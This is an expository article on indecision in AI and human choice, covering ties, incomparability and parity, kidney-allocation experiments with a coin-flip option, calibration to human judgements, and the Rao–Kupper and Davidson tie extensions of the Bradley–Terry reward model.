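# Indecision in AI Decision-Making: Ties, Random Tie-Breaking and Abstention

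## What indecision is and how a model can express it

Indecision is the state of not strictly preferring either of two options, whatever the cause. The word can also mean the answer that a chooser gives to report that state. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have studied indecision in people for decades. It now matters in artificial intelligence too, because engineers ask AI systems to compare things (two drafts of an answer, two candidates for a treatment) and train those systems partly on comparisons that people have made. Many such comparisons are forced choices, in which the respondent must name one of the options and cannot report indecision. Flanigan and Si (2026) point out in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that this method assumes people can always answer decisively.

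Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it. They are the same age and have the same number of dependants, but patient A has three alcoholic drinks a week and patient B has four. This example simplifies the cases in *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), where survey participants chose between patients described by age, drinking and young dependants. Someone who says "I can't choose" between A and B could be in one of several different states of mind.

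The obvious reason for indecision is a tie. The chooser thinks the two patients are equally good candidates, or that a difference of one drink a week between them is too small to matter, and would be content with either.

Incomparability is harder to find in this pair because the patients differ on a single scale. If B were twenty years older and had two small children, A would have more years to gain, but B would have children who depend on B. A chooser may then judge the two claims incomparable in the broad sense, meaning that neither claim is better and the two are not equal.

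The altered case also shows conflict between values, which is a fact about the chooser and not about the options. Flanigan and Si model a person as holding several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of what should happen. The person is conflicted when strong priorities point opposite ways, as when a runaway trolley will kill either their mother or a thousand strangers. Indifference arises when no priority favours either side, and their example is a trolley about to hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag. A forced choice produces a one-word answer in both situations, so it doesn't show whether the person was conflicted or indifferent. Conflict doesn't always mean the options are incomparable, because one value may outweigh the other even if the chooser hasn't worked that out.

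Sometimes the chooser lacks a fact. A doctor who does not know how long each patient would live with the transplant may decline to choose, and a test result would end her indecision where further reflection would not. Other people do not want the responsibility of choosing. McElfresh and colleagues cite findings in moral psychology that people often "do not want to play god" and would like somebody or something else to decide. Such a person may report indecision while privately thinking that A is the better candidate.

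McElfresh and colleagues express some of these causes as formulas. In their model, the chooser scores each possible response and, apart from random noise, gives the one with the highest score. In the formulas, *u*(A) is the value of giving A the kidney and λ is a threshold.

- Small difference: choosing A scores *u*(A) − *u*(B), and indecision scores λ.
- Low desirability: choosing A scores *u*(A), and indecision scores λ, so the chooser declines when neither patient seems good enough. A companion formula covers people who decline because both patients seem very deserving.
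- Conflict: choosing A scores the smallest advantage A has over B on any single feature, and indecision scores λ, so the chooser declines unless one patient is ahead on every feature by enough.

If *u*(A) = 10, *u*(B) = 9.8 and λ = 0.5, then without noise the first rule results in indecision and the second in choosing A. The same values can therefore lead to different answers, and a "can't choose" answer doesn't show which rule produced it.

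### Telling a tie from incomparability

Philosophers distinguish the first two states with a small-improvement test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea, as applied to preferences, to a hint by Leonard Savage in 1954 and a 1958 version by Duncan Luce, who credited Howard Raiffa.

1. The chooser judges that A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. Someone improves A slightly. The chooser judges the improved version, A+, to be better than A.
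3. The chooser compares A+ with B.
4. If A+ is still not better than B, then A and B were not equal.

The last step follows from the meaning of equality. If two parcels weigh exactly the same, anything heavier than the first is also heavier than the second. Likewise, if A and B were equally good, A+ would have to be better than B as well as A.

In the original pair, if A has two drinks instead of three, a chooser who held the two patients exactly equal must now prefer A. In the altered pair, the younger patient and the older parent, a thoughtful person who could not choose before might agree that one drink fewer makes A a slightly better candidate than before, yet still be unable to choose. That continued indecision would show that the person never considered the patients tied.

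A tie can look like incomparability in this test if "tie" includes differences too small to matter. Suppose the chooser ignores any gap of one drink or less, so that A (three drinks) and B (four) tie. Cutting B's drinking to two is a noticeable improvement, but B is then only one drink better than A, so the chooser is still undecided. An improvement of more than twice the ignored gap always settles a tie of this kind, so cutting B to one drink would settle this one. In practice, one would try several improvements of increasing size and see whether the indecision soon ends.

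The test also does not distinguish between the remaining causes. A person who refuses the responsibility will keep refusing even if one option improves greatly, and the doctor who is waiting for a test result may keep waiting. The test is informative only when the chooser has the relevant facts and is willing to decide.

### Parity, ignorance or vagueness

Philosophers dispute what the test shows. On the traditional reading, two options cannot be compared if neither is better and they are not equal. This reading assumes that if two things are comparable, one must be better than, worse than or equal to the other. In *The Possibility of Parity*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2002) calls this assumption the Trichotomy Thesis and rejects it. She proposes a fourth relation, being "on a par". Options on a par are comparable, and she calls options "incomparable" only when no positive relation holds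 between them. Parity is therefore one explanation of incomparability in the broad sense, but not in hers.

In her main argument, Chang supposes that neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and that they are not equally creative. She then imagines a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the last in a single respect, and ends with a hopeless one she names Talentlessi. Mozart is clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so those two are comparable. Chang holds that a small change in one respect cannot make a comparable pair of such different artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Since the small-improvement test has already ruled out better, worse and equal, some other relation must hold between Mozart and Michelangelo.

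The chaining argument depends on the principle about small changes, which Chang herself limits. The principle fails where a rule, rather than a weighing of considerations, fixes the comparison. Suppose two states of affairs give two people well-being of (10, 9) and (9, 10), and the rule counts one state as better only if someone gains and nobody loses. The two states are incomparable under that rule. Raising the 9 in the second state to 10 makes that state better, so one small change has created comparability. Andersson, in *Parity and Comparability*, objects that the chaining argument begs the question. The objection has some force, because a person who already thinks Mozart and Michelangelo incomparable has little reason to grant the principle at every step of the series.

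Another camp, the epistemicists, think that one option is better or the two are equal, but that we do not know which. Chang replies with an example in which you taste a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and find neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would be better than the first tea, but still not better than the coffee. You know how each tastes to you, so it would be odd to say that you are ignorant of your own taste. She grants that a sceptic could accept this and still defend epistemicism about careers or justice, where nobody has that kind of authority. For those cases she makes a weaker argument, that careful people who have examined all the evidence often conclude that neither option is better, and that epistemicists need to explain why such people are so regularly wrong. Epistemicism is easier to defend in the kidney case than in the coffee case, because so much about the patients'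 futures is unknown.

A third reading is that "better than" is vague, as "bald" is. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not, and counting their hairs does not settle the matter. On this view, it is indeterminate which of the three ordinary relations holds between the two patients. John Broome is the view's best-known defender. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his argument depends on a "collapsing principle" about comparatives, to which critics have produced many counterexamples. Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the view without that principle, arguing that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases. Espinoza, in *The small improvement argument* (2008), makes the more limited point that the test cannot distinguish incomparability from this sort of indeterminacy.

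Chang replies that a coin flip is good enough for classifying a borderline case but cannot settle a hard comparison. If Jack and Jill each have to sort Herbert, who is borderline bald, into a "bald" or "not bald" pile, they may as well flip coins, and they have no real disagreement if the coins land differently. If they differ over whether Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo, they have something to argue about, and a coin would not settle who is right. The same is true of which of two acts is morally better. Defenders of vagueness can answer that Jack and Jill are arguing only over how to weigh the considerations, and that each eligible weighting is one more way of making a vague term precise. Chang thinks that a disagreement over weightings is itself substantive.

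Chang's claim concerns only the question of which option is better, considered outside any practical setting. She accepts that a person who must decide at once may choose arbitrarily, so her argument does not forbid a hospital from drawing lots between two patients on a par. However, the draw would not determine which patient had the better claim. McElfresh and colleagues apply Chang's phrase "the possibility of parity" to indecision over differences too small to perceive, but the connection is loose because Chang's examples are pairs whose differences are large and obvious.

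### An undecided person and a divided group

Indecision occurs within a single mind, while disagreement occurs between people, each of whom may be quite decided. If 50 of 100 people are certain that patient A should have the kidney and the other 50 are certain that patient B should, the group disagrees but no one in it is undecided. In another group of 100, every person might be undecided and flip a coin to choose.

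When forced to choose between the two patients, the groups produce similar totals. The first gives exactly 50 votes to each patient, and the second, if its members pick at random, gives about 50 to each, usually within ten votes either way. Adding "flip a coin" as a third answer distinguishes the groups, because the first still gives 50 votes to each patient while all 100 members of the second choose the coin. Repeating the forced choice would also distinguish them, since members of the first group would give the same answer again and about half of the second would switch.

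The groups also call for different treatment. Everyone in the second group wants a coin flip. In the first group, any allocation overrides fifty people who hold a definite view, and nobody asked for a coin flip. Flipping one may still be fair, but the justification has to be fairness between the two camps. The human choice distribution, the share of a group who give each answer, can distinguish these groups only if people were allowed to answer that they were undecided.

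### How a model can show that it is undecided

An AI system can express indecision in several ways. The plainest is an explicit answer, such as "tie" or "flip a coin". The wording matters because different phrases fit different causes. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) gave language models kidney cases and offered them a coin flip and, in separate trials, the answers "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". A model that chooses "I need more information" is reporting missing facts, while one that chooses "Both patients are too similar" is reporting a tie. "Flip a coin" names a procedure and is compatible with nearly any cause.

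A system can also pick at random, which in the strict sense means using a chance device with known probabilities. Unless the system discloses this, the person who receives the answer "patient A" cannot tell it from a firm judgement. The system can instead abstain, leaving the matter open, which is worthwhile when its probability of being right falls below a confidence threshold. Abstention is called deferral when it hands the decision to a named person or system, such as the transplant committee. Finally, the system can state probabilities, though "50 per cent for A" is ambiguous. It could mean the probability that A would live longer, that A has the better moral claim, or that a person asked at random would pick A.

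Researchers often look at how a model's answers vary when they ask it the same question many times. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and sampling means drawing one at random according to those probabilities. To compute the probabilities, the software divides the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature, T, and then applies the softmax function. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) gives the formula. A low T concentrates the draws on the most probable token, while a high T spreads them more evenly.

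If the raw score is 1 for answering "A" and 0 for "B", the model answers "A" in about 73 per cent of draws at temperature T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 62 per cent at T = 2. The operator has changed only the temperature; the scores and the patients are the same. This is one reason why varying answers are not by themselves a report of indecision.

Variation across repeated runs is an imperfect sign of indecision. Each answer reads only "A" or "B", so a hospital that asks once gets what looks like a decision. A model that answers "these patients are tied" on every one of a hundred runs, meanwhile, reports indecision each time but shows no variation. Variation may also come from an unclear prompt, or from training on text by people who disagreed, in which case it would resemble a divided group rather than an undecided person. Dickerson and colleagues ran each model through one set of 14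 choices 60 times at temperature 1 and compared the spread with human answers, but to measure indecision they added an explicit option for it. They deny that repeated runs of one model approximate the differences among people, and defend the comparison on the narrower ground that a hospital using one system would query it repeatedly.

### Two senses of calibration

How good a model's probabilities are depends on what they should match. Calibration to correctness means that answers given with probability *p* are right in a share *p* of cases. If a model gives 50 answers with probability 0.8 each and 40 are right, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration to human choices means that the probabilities match the shares of people who give each answer. If 60 of 100 people choose A, 25 choose B and 15 would flip a coin, a calibrated model assigns these responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and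 0.15.

The first sense needs a right answer, and the kidney case may not have one. A common substitute is to count the majority's answer as correct. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) tests this approach on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, each with 100 human judgements. It constructs an ideal predictor whose probabilities match the human shares exactly. The predictor's most probable answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100 per cent, but its average confidence is only about 75 per cent because people disagree. The standard measure, which averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, therefore gives it an error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained model. The predictor could reduce this error only by departing from the human shares.

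Dogah found the same tension when setting the temperature. For each of nine combinations of model and dataset, he fitted one temperature to single "correct" labels and another to the shares of people who chose each label. The second temperature was always higher, at 1.26 to 3.48 times the first, so a model tuned to the correct labels was too confident to match the spread of human opinion. His language models had at most 340 million parameters, which is small by current standards, and he does not extend the result to larger ones.

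When people are forced to choose, a model that matches the share choosing each option can't show whether they disagreed or were undecided. A model that assigns 0.5 to each patient is equally well calibrated to a hundred people who are certain but evenly split and to a hundred who would all have flipped a coin.

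## How people behave when they may decline to choose

The simplest way to measure indecision is to offer it as an answer. McElfresh and colleagues did so in a pilot experiment with American workers from the online platform Mechanical Turk. Everyone answered the same 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. The instructions warned that a patient who missed out would probably die within a year. Sixty people had to name a patient. Another 62 could also answer "flip a coin to decide who receives the kidney". (An appendix gives slightly smaller groups, but only these sizes fit the vote totals.)

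The people who had the coin option used it for 275 of their 930 answers. They chose the patient who was more popular on that question 581 times and the less popular one 74 times. The forced group chose the more popular patient 751 times and the less popular one 149 times.

### What to do with the coin flips

The size of the majority depends on how one counts the 275 flips.

| Way of counting | Majority votes | Minority votes | Majority's share |
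|---|---|---|---|
| Coin group, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 88.7% |
| Coin group, each flip worth half a vote to each patient | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77.3% |
| Forced group | 751 | 149 | 83.4% |

Leaving coin flips out of the count is harmless if the people who flip would otherwise have voted like everyone else. The group that had to choose should then show the same majority as the firm votes in the group that could flip. Counting each flip as half a vote for each option is right if people who want to flip choose at random when they can't. McElfresh and colleagues tested and rejected both hypotheses (p < 0.01). Their test treats all the answers as independent, although each person gave 15, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-values suggest.

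A rough calculation shows how people who asked for a coin flip would probably have voted if forced to choose. At the forced group's rate, 930 answers would have included 776 votes for the majority patients, 195 more than the coin group cast. So about 195 of the 275 flips, or 71 per cent, would have become majority votes. This assumes that the two groups were alike and that offering a coin only led some people to flip instead of naming a patient. If so, many people who asked for a coin leaned towards one patient, though less strongly than the people who named one.

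Letting people decline to choose can change which option wins. McElfresh and colleagues imagine 16 people who, when forced to choose, give ten votes to X and six to Y. If they may decline, four choose X, five choose Y and seven decline, which puts Y ahead. On each of the pilot's 15 questions, the same patient led in both groups, but the margins differed greatly. On one question the forced group voted 54 to 6, which looks like near-consensus. In the coin group, 22 people chose the leading patient, five chose the other and 35 wanted to flip a coin.

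McElfresh and colleagues describe the same pattern for two patients who differ by one drink a week, and argue that forced choice is biased against the patient who drinks more. The bias matters most when an engineer turns the votes into a rule, because a rule that follows the forced majority would always give the kidney to the lighter drinker, even though most people would have given both patients an equal chance if they had the option.

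### Five rules for declining

McElfresh and colleagues proposed five rules that might explain the flips, three of which appear above as formulas. As before, *u*(A) is the value of giving A the kidney and λ is a threshold. Swapping A and B gives the score for choosing B.

| The chooser declines when | Score for choosing A | Score for declining |
|---|---|---|
| the difference is small | *u*(A) − *u*(B) | λ |
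| the difference is large | *u*(A) − *u*(B) | 2 × (higher *u* − lower *u*) − λ |
| both options are bad | *u*(A) | λ |
| both options are good | *u*(A) | 2 × (lower *u*) − λ |
| neither option dominates | A's smallest advantage over B on any single feature | λ |

The large-difference rule seems counterintuitive, since a clear gap should make choosing easier, and McElfresh and colleagues included it only for completeness. The both-good rule has some support from consumer research, which finds that people facing two very attractive options sometimes avoid the painful trade-off. Its formula is stricter than its name suggests, because the chooser declines only if the worse option exceeds λ by at least as much as the better option exceeds the worse. A proof in the appendix uses a different score, under which the chooser declines whenever both options exceed λ.

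Each score includes random noise, so the rules give probabilities rather than fixed answers. Gumbel noise is convenient because the probabilities then follow the softmax function. The probability of an answer is *e* raised to its score without the noise, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all three answers.

Suppose patient A is young and has no children, patient B is older and has two, and both drink the same amount. A chooser gives A 3 points for age, gives B 1 point for age and 1 for the children, and ignores drinking. Then *u*(A) = 3 and *u*(B) = 2. Let λ be 0.5.

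Under the small-difference rule, choosing A scores 1, choosing B scores −1 and declining, which means flipping a coin, scores 0.5. The softmax converts these scores to probabilities of 57 per cent for A, 8 per cent for B and 35 per cent for the coin. Under the dominance rule, A's worst comparison is on children, where A is one point behind, so choosing A scores −1. B is two points behind on age, so choosing B scores −2, and declining still scores 0.5. The probabilities become 17, 6 and 77 per cent. The coin is now more than twice as likely, although the chooser's view of the two patients hasn't changed. Because the choice is noisy, a chooser using the small-difference rule with λ = 0.5 would flip only 45 per cent of the time even if the two patients had exactly equal value.

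McElfresh and colleagues also model what such a chooser does under a forced choice. The chooser first draws an answer from the three probabilities. If the draw is "flip a coin", then with probability *q* the chooser keeps drawing until a patient comes up, and otherwise picks a patient at random. In the small-difference example, A's chance is 88 per cent if *q* = 1, which is equivalent to dropping the flips from the count, and 75 per cent if *q* = 0, which is equivalent to splitting them equally between the patients. The pilot's totals fit a *q* of about 0.54. Roughly half the undecided people may have leaned as the decided ones did while the rest didn't lean at all, or nearly all of them may have leaned a little. The totals are consistent with either explanation.

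### Which rule fits which people

A second experiment collected enough answers from each person to fit the rules to individuals. After attention checks, each group had 132 people, who each compared 40 pairs of patients whose ages, drinking and dependants were randomly drawn. In the coin group, 26 people never flipped the coin. McElfresh and colleagues left them out of the fits because no rule for declining could explain their answers.

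For each remaining person, they fitted the five rules on 20 answers and tested them on the other 20. They did the same for a standard logit model of choice, a random guesser and a small neural network. The table shows how many people each one fitted best.

| Model | Coin group (106 people) | Forced group (132 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Small difference | 29 | 26 |
| Large difference | 11 | 31 |
| Both bad | 8 | 1 |
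| Both good | 22 | 1 |
| Neither dominates | 0 | 2 |
| Standard logit | 5 | 4 |
| Random guesser | 1 | 6 |
| Neural network | 30 | 61 |

The text and the table's caption are inconsistent about whether the ranking used the training or test answers. It almost certainly used the test answers. The network reproduced the training answers nearly perfectly for at least half the people, so it would have come first far more often in a ranking based on them.

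No rule was clearly best. The small-difference rule, the closest to the usual assumption that undecided people see a tie, came first for 27 per cent of the coin group. McElfresh and colleagues conclude that people decline for different reasons. This is plausible, but 20 answers are very few to test it with. Fitting a rule means estimating three weights and a threshold, and if people flipped as often as in the pilot, a typical training set held about six flips. The rules also performed almost equally well. On the test answers, the small-difference rule typically gave 43 per cent probability to the person's actual answer, and the both-good rule gave 44 per cent. Over 20 answers, that gap amounts to odds of only about 1.5 to 1 for one rule over the other. The network typically scored 32 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing, so it predicted some people very well and was worse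 than guessing for many others.

The network did poorly because it had too little data. When McElfresh and colleagues pooled the training answers of 20 people from the coin group, it was the worst predictor of the group's answers, but with 100 people it was the best.

The dominance rule was not the best fit for anyone in the coin group, but conflict between features may still be what makes people flip, because the rule is an extreme version of that idea. One patient is ahead on all three random features in at most a quarter of pairs, so unless λ is negative, the rule predicts coin flips nearly everywhere. A milder rule, under which only a serious conflict leads to a flip, might have fit better.

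McElfresh and colleagues also report that the two difference rules predicted forced answers better than the standard logit, and take this as a sign that people use an indecision rule even when they must choose. But the better fit may come from how the models were scaled. The fitting procedure capped every weight at 1, and for the same weights the difference rules double the gap between the scores for A and B, so they can describe more decisive people than the logit can. In the forced group, the small-difference and large-difference rules had identical typical fits, and the two desirability rules did about as well as the logit. Both results are what one would expect if the doubling, rather than the indecision rule, improved the fit.

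The participants in both experiments were Americans recruited online, most of them white. Dickerson and colleagues, who asked language models similar kidney questions, caution that norms about indecision may differ in other cultures and institutions.

### The same question on different days

Repeating a forced choice is another way to look for indecision, because an undecided person should sometimes switch. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, invited people to up to ten sessions over two weeks, each with 60 forced choices between kidney patients. In the larger of their two studies, six pairs came back twice in every session, with the positions of the patients and their features shuffled to make the pairs harder to recognise. The results cover only the 52 of 82 recruits who gave at least half of the 600 answers. The paper measures stability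 as the share of a person's answers to a pair that match their more frequent answer, so it can't fall below 50 per cent.

People were at least 99 per cent stable on each of the three pairs that had an obvious answer. On the three controversial pairs, average stability was 86 to 88 per cent. Only five people never switched on any pair. Few of the switches can have been accidental, because each choice brought up a confirmation window and people went back to change their choice less than 2 per cent of the time.

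These figures help to distinguish indecision within a person from disagreement between people. In one controversial pair, patient A would gain ten years of life and had an elderly dependant, while patient B would gain twenty and had none. The answers split 53 to 47, yet people were 86 per cent stable. Someone who flipped a fair coin on all 20 occasions would score about 59 per cent on this measure, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. So the near-even split came mostly from people who disagreed with each other but kept to their own answers, and only partly from people who wavered.

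Haste does not seem to explain the wavering. On that pair, people took 13.7 seconds on average when they gave their less usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave their usual one. Boerstler and colleagues suspected that people wavered because the choices were close. To test this, they estimated how much weight each person put on each feature, using the Bradley–Terry model, in which a larger gap in score makes the higher-scoring patient more likely to be chosen. On the controversial pairs, people answered more consistently when the estimated gap between the two patients was larger (rank correlation 0.54). The test is partly circular, because the answers used to estimate the weights included the repeated ones, and a person who keeps switching on a pair pulls the estimated gap towards zero. Still, the longer response times also suggest that the choices were close.

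Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person in two sessions agreed on about 80 per cent of pairs, and models of two different people on 73 per cent. The difference is small, but fitting a model to 60 answers introduces errors. Even for an artificial chooser that followed one fixed rule throughout, models of different sessions agreed on only 89 per cent of pairs.

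Response times and correlations don't show what a person was thinking. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public while they chose between patients in two of the unstable pairs and a third pair tailored to each person. During the interviews, four people changed an opinion about which features mattered, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgements.

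When the features conflicted, people often gave an answer that didn't show how hard the choice had been. One interviewee, choosing between a patient with a dependant and another with more years to gain, described being "in a spot of indecisiveness" and chose the one with more years to gain. Another felt that the good and bad points cancelled out, and gave the kidney to whoever had waited longest. A survey would have recorded a firm preference in both cases, even though the second interviewee had judged the patients about equal and used waiting time as a tie-breaker. Four others wanted more information and said that it might change their judgement. One person liked the idea of a computer deciding because they would "not have to feel regret or guilt about it".

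These remarks match several of the causes of indecision: ties, missing facts and reluctance to take responsibility. Twenty interviews can't show how common each cause is, but they suggest that a rule fitted to forced answers may wrongly treat a tie-breaker as a value. If the interviewee who fell back on waiting time did so often, a model would learn that waiting time matters a great deal to that person, even though it matters only when everything else is equal.

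### Choosing at random on purpose

People may switch their answers deliberately. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; final version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva tested whether they do. Eighty students at the University of California, Los Angeles chose between two lotteries at a time, each with four equally likely prizes in tokens worth five cents. The experimenters paid out one randomly chosen round, so nobody could gain by collecting a portfolio of different lotteries.

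In the first part, each question came back several times, far apart and without warning. Ninety per cent of the students gave different answers to the same question at least once. A change of mood or lapse of attention could explain that. In a later part, the students saw a question three times in a row and knew that it would repeat. Tastes are unlikely to change within seconds, and a person who has just worked out which lottery is better has no reason to work it out again. Yet 71 per cent gave different answers at least once. Most of those who varied their answers said afterwards that they had done it on purpose, typically to hedge or diversify.

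Almost all the variation came in questions where neither lottery was clearly better, such as (38, 38, 38, 77) against (16, 16, 94, 94), whose average prizes differ by 7.25 tokens. Almost nobody varied their answer between (17, 17, 18, 18) and a certain 17, where the averages differ by only half a token, because the first lottery is never worse. A near-tie in value therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and Agranov and Ortoleva found that closeness in expected value or utility predicted variation poorly. Boerstler and colleagues, however, found more switching where the estimated gap was small. In most studies the close questions also have conflicting features, but Agranov and Ortoleva designed their lotteries to separate the two.

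On one of the far-apart repetitions, the students could also pay a token to let a simulated coin choose. Twenty-nine per cent did so at least once. This is puzzling under standard theory. A coin flip between a lottery worth 10 to you and one worth 8 is worth 9, so flipping can never beat the better lottery, and if the two are equal there is no reason to pay. In the model that Agranov and Ortoleva favour, each person has several utility functions and judges a gamble by the most pessimistic of them. As a simplified example, suppose lottery P is worth 10 by one of your standards and 2 by another, while Q is worth 2 and 10. Either lottery alone has a worst value of 2. An even mixture is worth 6 by both standards, so a cautious person would pay something for the coin.

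Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that the case for deliberate randomising assumes that tastes and information stay fixed between consecutive repetitions of a question. Telling people that a question will be asked three times may also suggest to some of them that variety is welcome. The option to pay for a coin flip is less open to this worry, though fewer people chose it. In their overview, *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (2022), Agranov and Ortoleva accept that changing tastes and mistakes also contribute to inconsistent choice.

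Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018), in *Flipping a coin*, found similar behaviour when the stakes were real. The German clearinghouse for university admissions required applicants to submit several rankings of universities at the same time. Only one ranking would count, and applicants couldn't predict which. An applicant with settled preferences and no strategic reason to vary the rankings should submit the same one each time. According to the 2022 overview, 14 per cent submitted inconsistent rankings. In the accompanying experiments, 28 per cent of participants gave different answers when asked twice about the same options, and 53 per cent decided by coin flip when it was free.

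*Flipping a Coin* (Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker, 2014), a working paper that preceded the article, explains the pattern differently. It proposes responsibility aversion, meaning that people like chance to decide because then the outcome isn't their doing. Hedging and responsibility aversion both predict that people will pay for a coin flip, but they have different implications for the design of AI systems. Someone who hedges between conflicting standards cares about the odds, while someone who wants to escape responsibility may be satisfied if a committee or a machine decides, whatever the odds.

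In one experiment described in the 2022 overview, about a third of participants chose to randomise between keeping €7.50 for themselves and a split of €5 each, but only 6 per cent did when both options were goods for themselves alone. Wording also seems to matter. When another experimenter offered the option "I am not sure what to choose", followed by a random draw, people took it less than 10 per cent of the time. The studies differ in other ways, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some reason to doubt that the 30 per cent rate of coin flips in the kidney pilot measures indecision in general. Some people who would never describe themselves as unsure may want a fair lottery between two patients, and some who are unsure may be reluctant to gamble with a life.

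A recent replication, *Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025), supports the view that conflict rather than difficulty leads people to vary their choices when lotteries are repeated. It again found persistent variation, which neither task difficulty nor mental load could explain. People varied their choices mainly when prominent attributes, such as the chances of the best and worst prizes, favored different options.

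### Several priorities in one person

Flanigan and Si base their model of indecision on this kind of conflict. They keep the evidence from each of a person's priorities separate, whereas most of the five rules of McElfresh and colleagues start from a single value for each patient. A single total would make conflict hard to distinguish from indifference, because a large advantage and a large disadvantage add up to about the same as a trivial advantage and a trivial disadvantage.

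They call both states latent, meaning that neither determines what the person will answer. When forced to choose, one conflicted person might follow their most important priority, another might lean towards a favoured side and a third might pick at random. The usual Bradley–Terry approach is the special case in which all the evidence is reduced to one score difference and any hesitation is treated as noise.

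The priorities in this model rank whole decision rules, and some of them can't be judged one case at a time. For example, someone may want older patients to receive a reasonable share of kidneys overall. That priority doesn't determine whether an older or a younger patient should get a particular kidney, because the answer depends on what happens in all the other cases. Flanigan and Si call such priorities inseparable. They show that forced comparisons of single cases can erase the most strongly inseparable ones, so that no number of answers would reveal them. Weaker versions survive but can look like inconsistency. Some of the switching that Boerstler and colleagues recorded might therefore come from people trying to be fair across a series of patients, although nobody has tested this.

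Flanigan and Si ran simulations to study the harm done by forcing an answer, leaving out inseparable priorities. Each simulated person had priorities tied to known features, such as the number of people saved. A learning program assigned a probability to every possible set of priorities, updated the probabilities after each answer and chose its next question to be as informative as possible. When undecided, the simulated people chose by their top priority, with a bias to one side, or at random, none of which the program accounted for. Its accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others.

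Letting the simulated people report indecision avoided the problem and made learning substantially faster. Learning was faster even when they reported only a generic "can't decide" that did not distinguish conflict from indifference.

A report of indecision can give more information than a choice. Suppose the program is estimating how many years of extra life a person would trade for one dependant, and the figure is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 16. The person compares a patient who has a dependant with another who would gain eight more years of life. A forced choice halves the range. Now suppose the person may decline to choose, and does so whenever the true figure is within a year of eight. Declining then narrows the range to between 7 and 9, which would otherwise take three forced choices. The chance of this on the first question is only one in eight, so that question yields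 about 1.4 bits of information on average, compared with 1 bit from a forced choice. Declining becomes more likely as the questions get closer to the person's true trade-off.

The example works because declining means that the options are close, and the program is told how close. The simulations have a similar advantage because the simulated people's reports follow from the priorities the program is meant to learn, but real people's reports may not. A person might decline to avoid responsibility even when one patient is far ahead, and a program that treated every coin flip as a sign of a close decision would then learn the wrong trade-off. Flanigan and Si offer evidence that people can plausibly give these richer answers, but the gain in speed was measured with simulated choosers.

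## Ties in preference models, reward models and AI judges

The simulated learners described above could use a report of indecision because their model included indecision as a possible outcome. The Bradley–Terry model, which engineers commonly use to turn comparisons into scores, allows only a win for one option or the other. It gives every option a positive number called its strength. If A and B have strengths *a* and *b*, A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*), so an option three times as strong as its rival wins 75 per cent of the time. Engineers usually work with the natural logarithm of the strength, called the reward, because the probability then depends only on the gap between the two rewards. If A's reward is 2 higher than B's, A is about 7.4 times as strong and wins 88 per cent of the time.

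If two answers have equal strengths, the model gives each a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, but an even split in a forced choice could come from undecided judges or from a divided group. Uneven results are ambiguous in the same way. Suppose 60 of 100 judges pick draft A of an answer over draft B. All 60 might be sure of A and the other 40 sure of B, or only 20 might be sure of A while the other 80 see no difference and split evenly. The fitted gap in strength is 0.41 in both cases, and more forced choices would make that estimate more precise without showing which case is true.

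### Two ways to add a tie

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning behind two classical extensions that give ties their own probability.

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper started in 1967 from the limits of perception. A judge perceives the gap between two options with some random error. In the Bradley–Terry model, the judge names A whenever the perceived gap is above zero. In Rao and Kupper's model, the judge names A only if the perceived gap exceeds a threshold α, names B only if it is below −α, and otherwise calls a tie. The errors follow the logistic distribution, so the probability of naming A is 1/(1 + *e*^(α − gap)). Writing *v* for *e*^α gives:

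- A wins: *a*/(*a* + *vb*)
- B wins: *b*/(*b* + *va*)
- Tie: (*v*² − 1)*ab* / ((*a* + *vb*)(*b* + *va*))

The probability of a tie is 1 minus the sum of the two winning probabilities. If *v* = 1, the threshold is zero and so is the probability of a tie.

Roger Davidson started in 1970 from a rule about choice. Luce's choice axiom requires the odds of A winning rather than B to be *a* to *b*, even when a tie is possible. Rao and Kupper's formulas break this rule. Davidson kept it and added a second requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities. The winning probabilities are then *ka* and *kb* for some number *k*, and the probability of a tie is 2*vk*√(*ab*). Since the three must add up to 1:

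- A wins: *a*/(*a* + *b* + 2*v*√(*ab*))
- B wins: *b*/(*a* + *b* + 2*v*√(*ab*))
- Tie: 2*v*√(*ab*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*v*√(*ab*))

The two *v*'s are not interchangeable, and notation varies. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) uses θ for Rao and Kupper's *v*. Some versions of Davidson's formula omit the 2, so their constant is twice as large.

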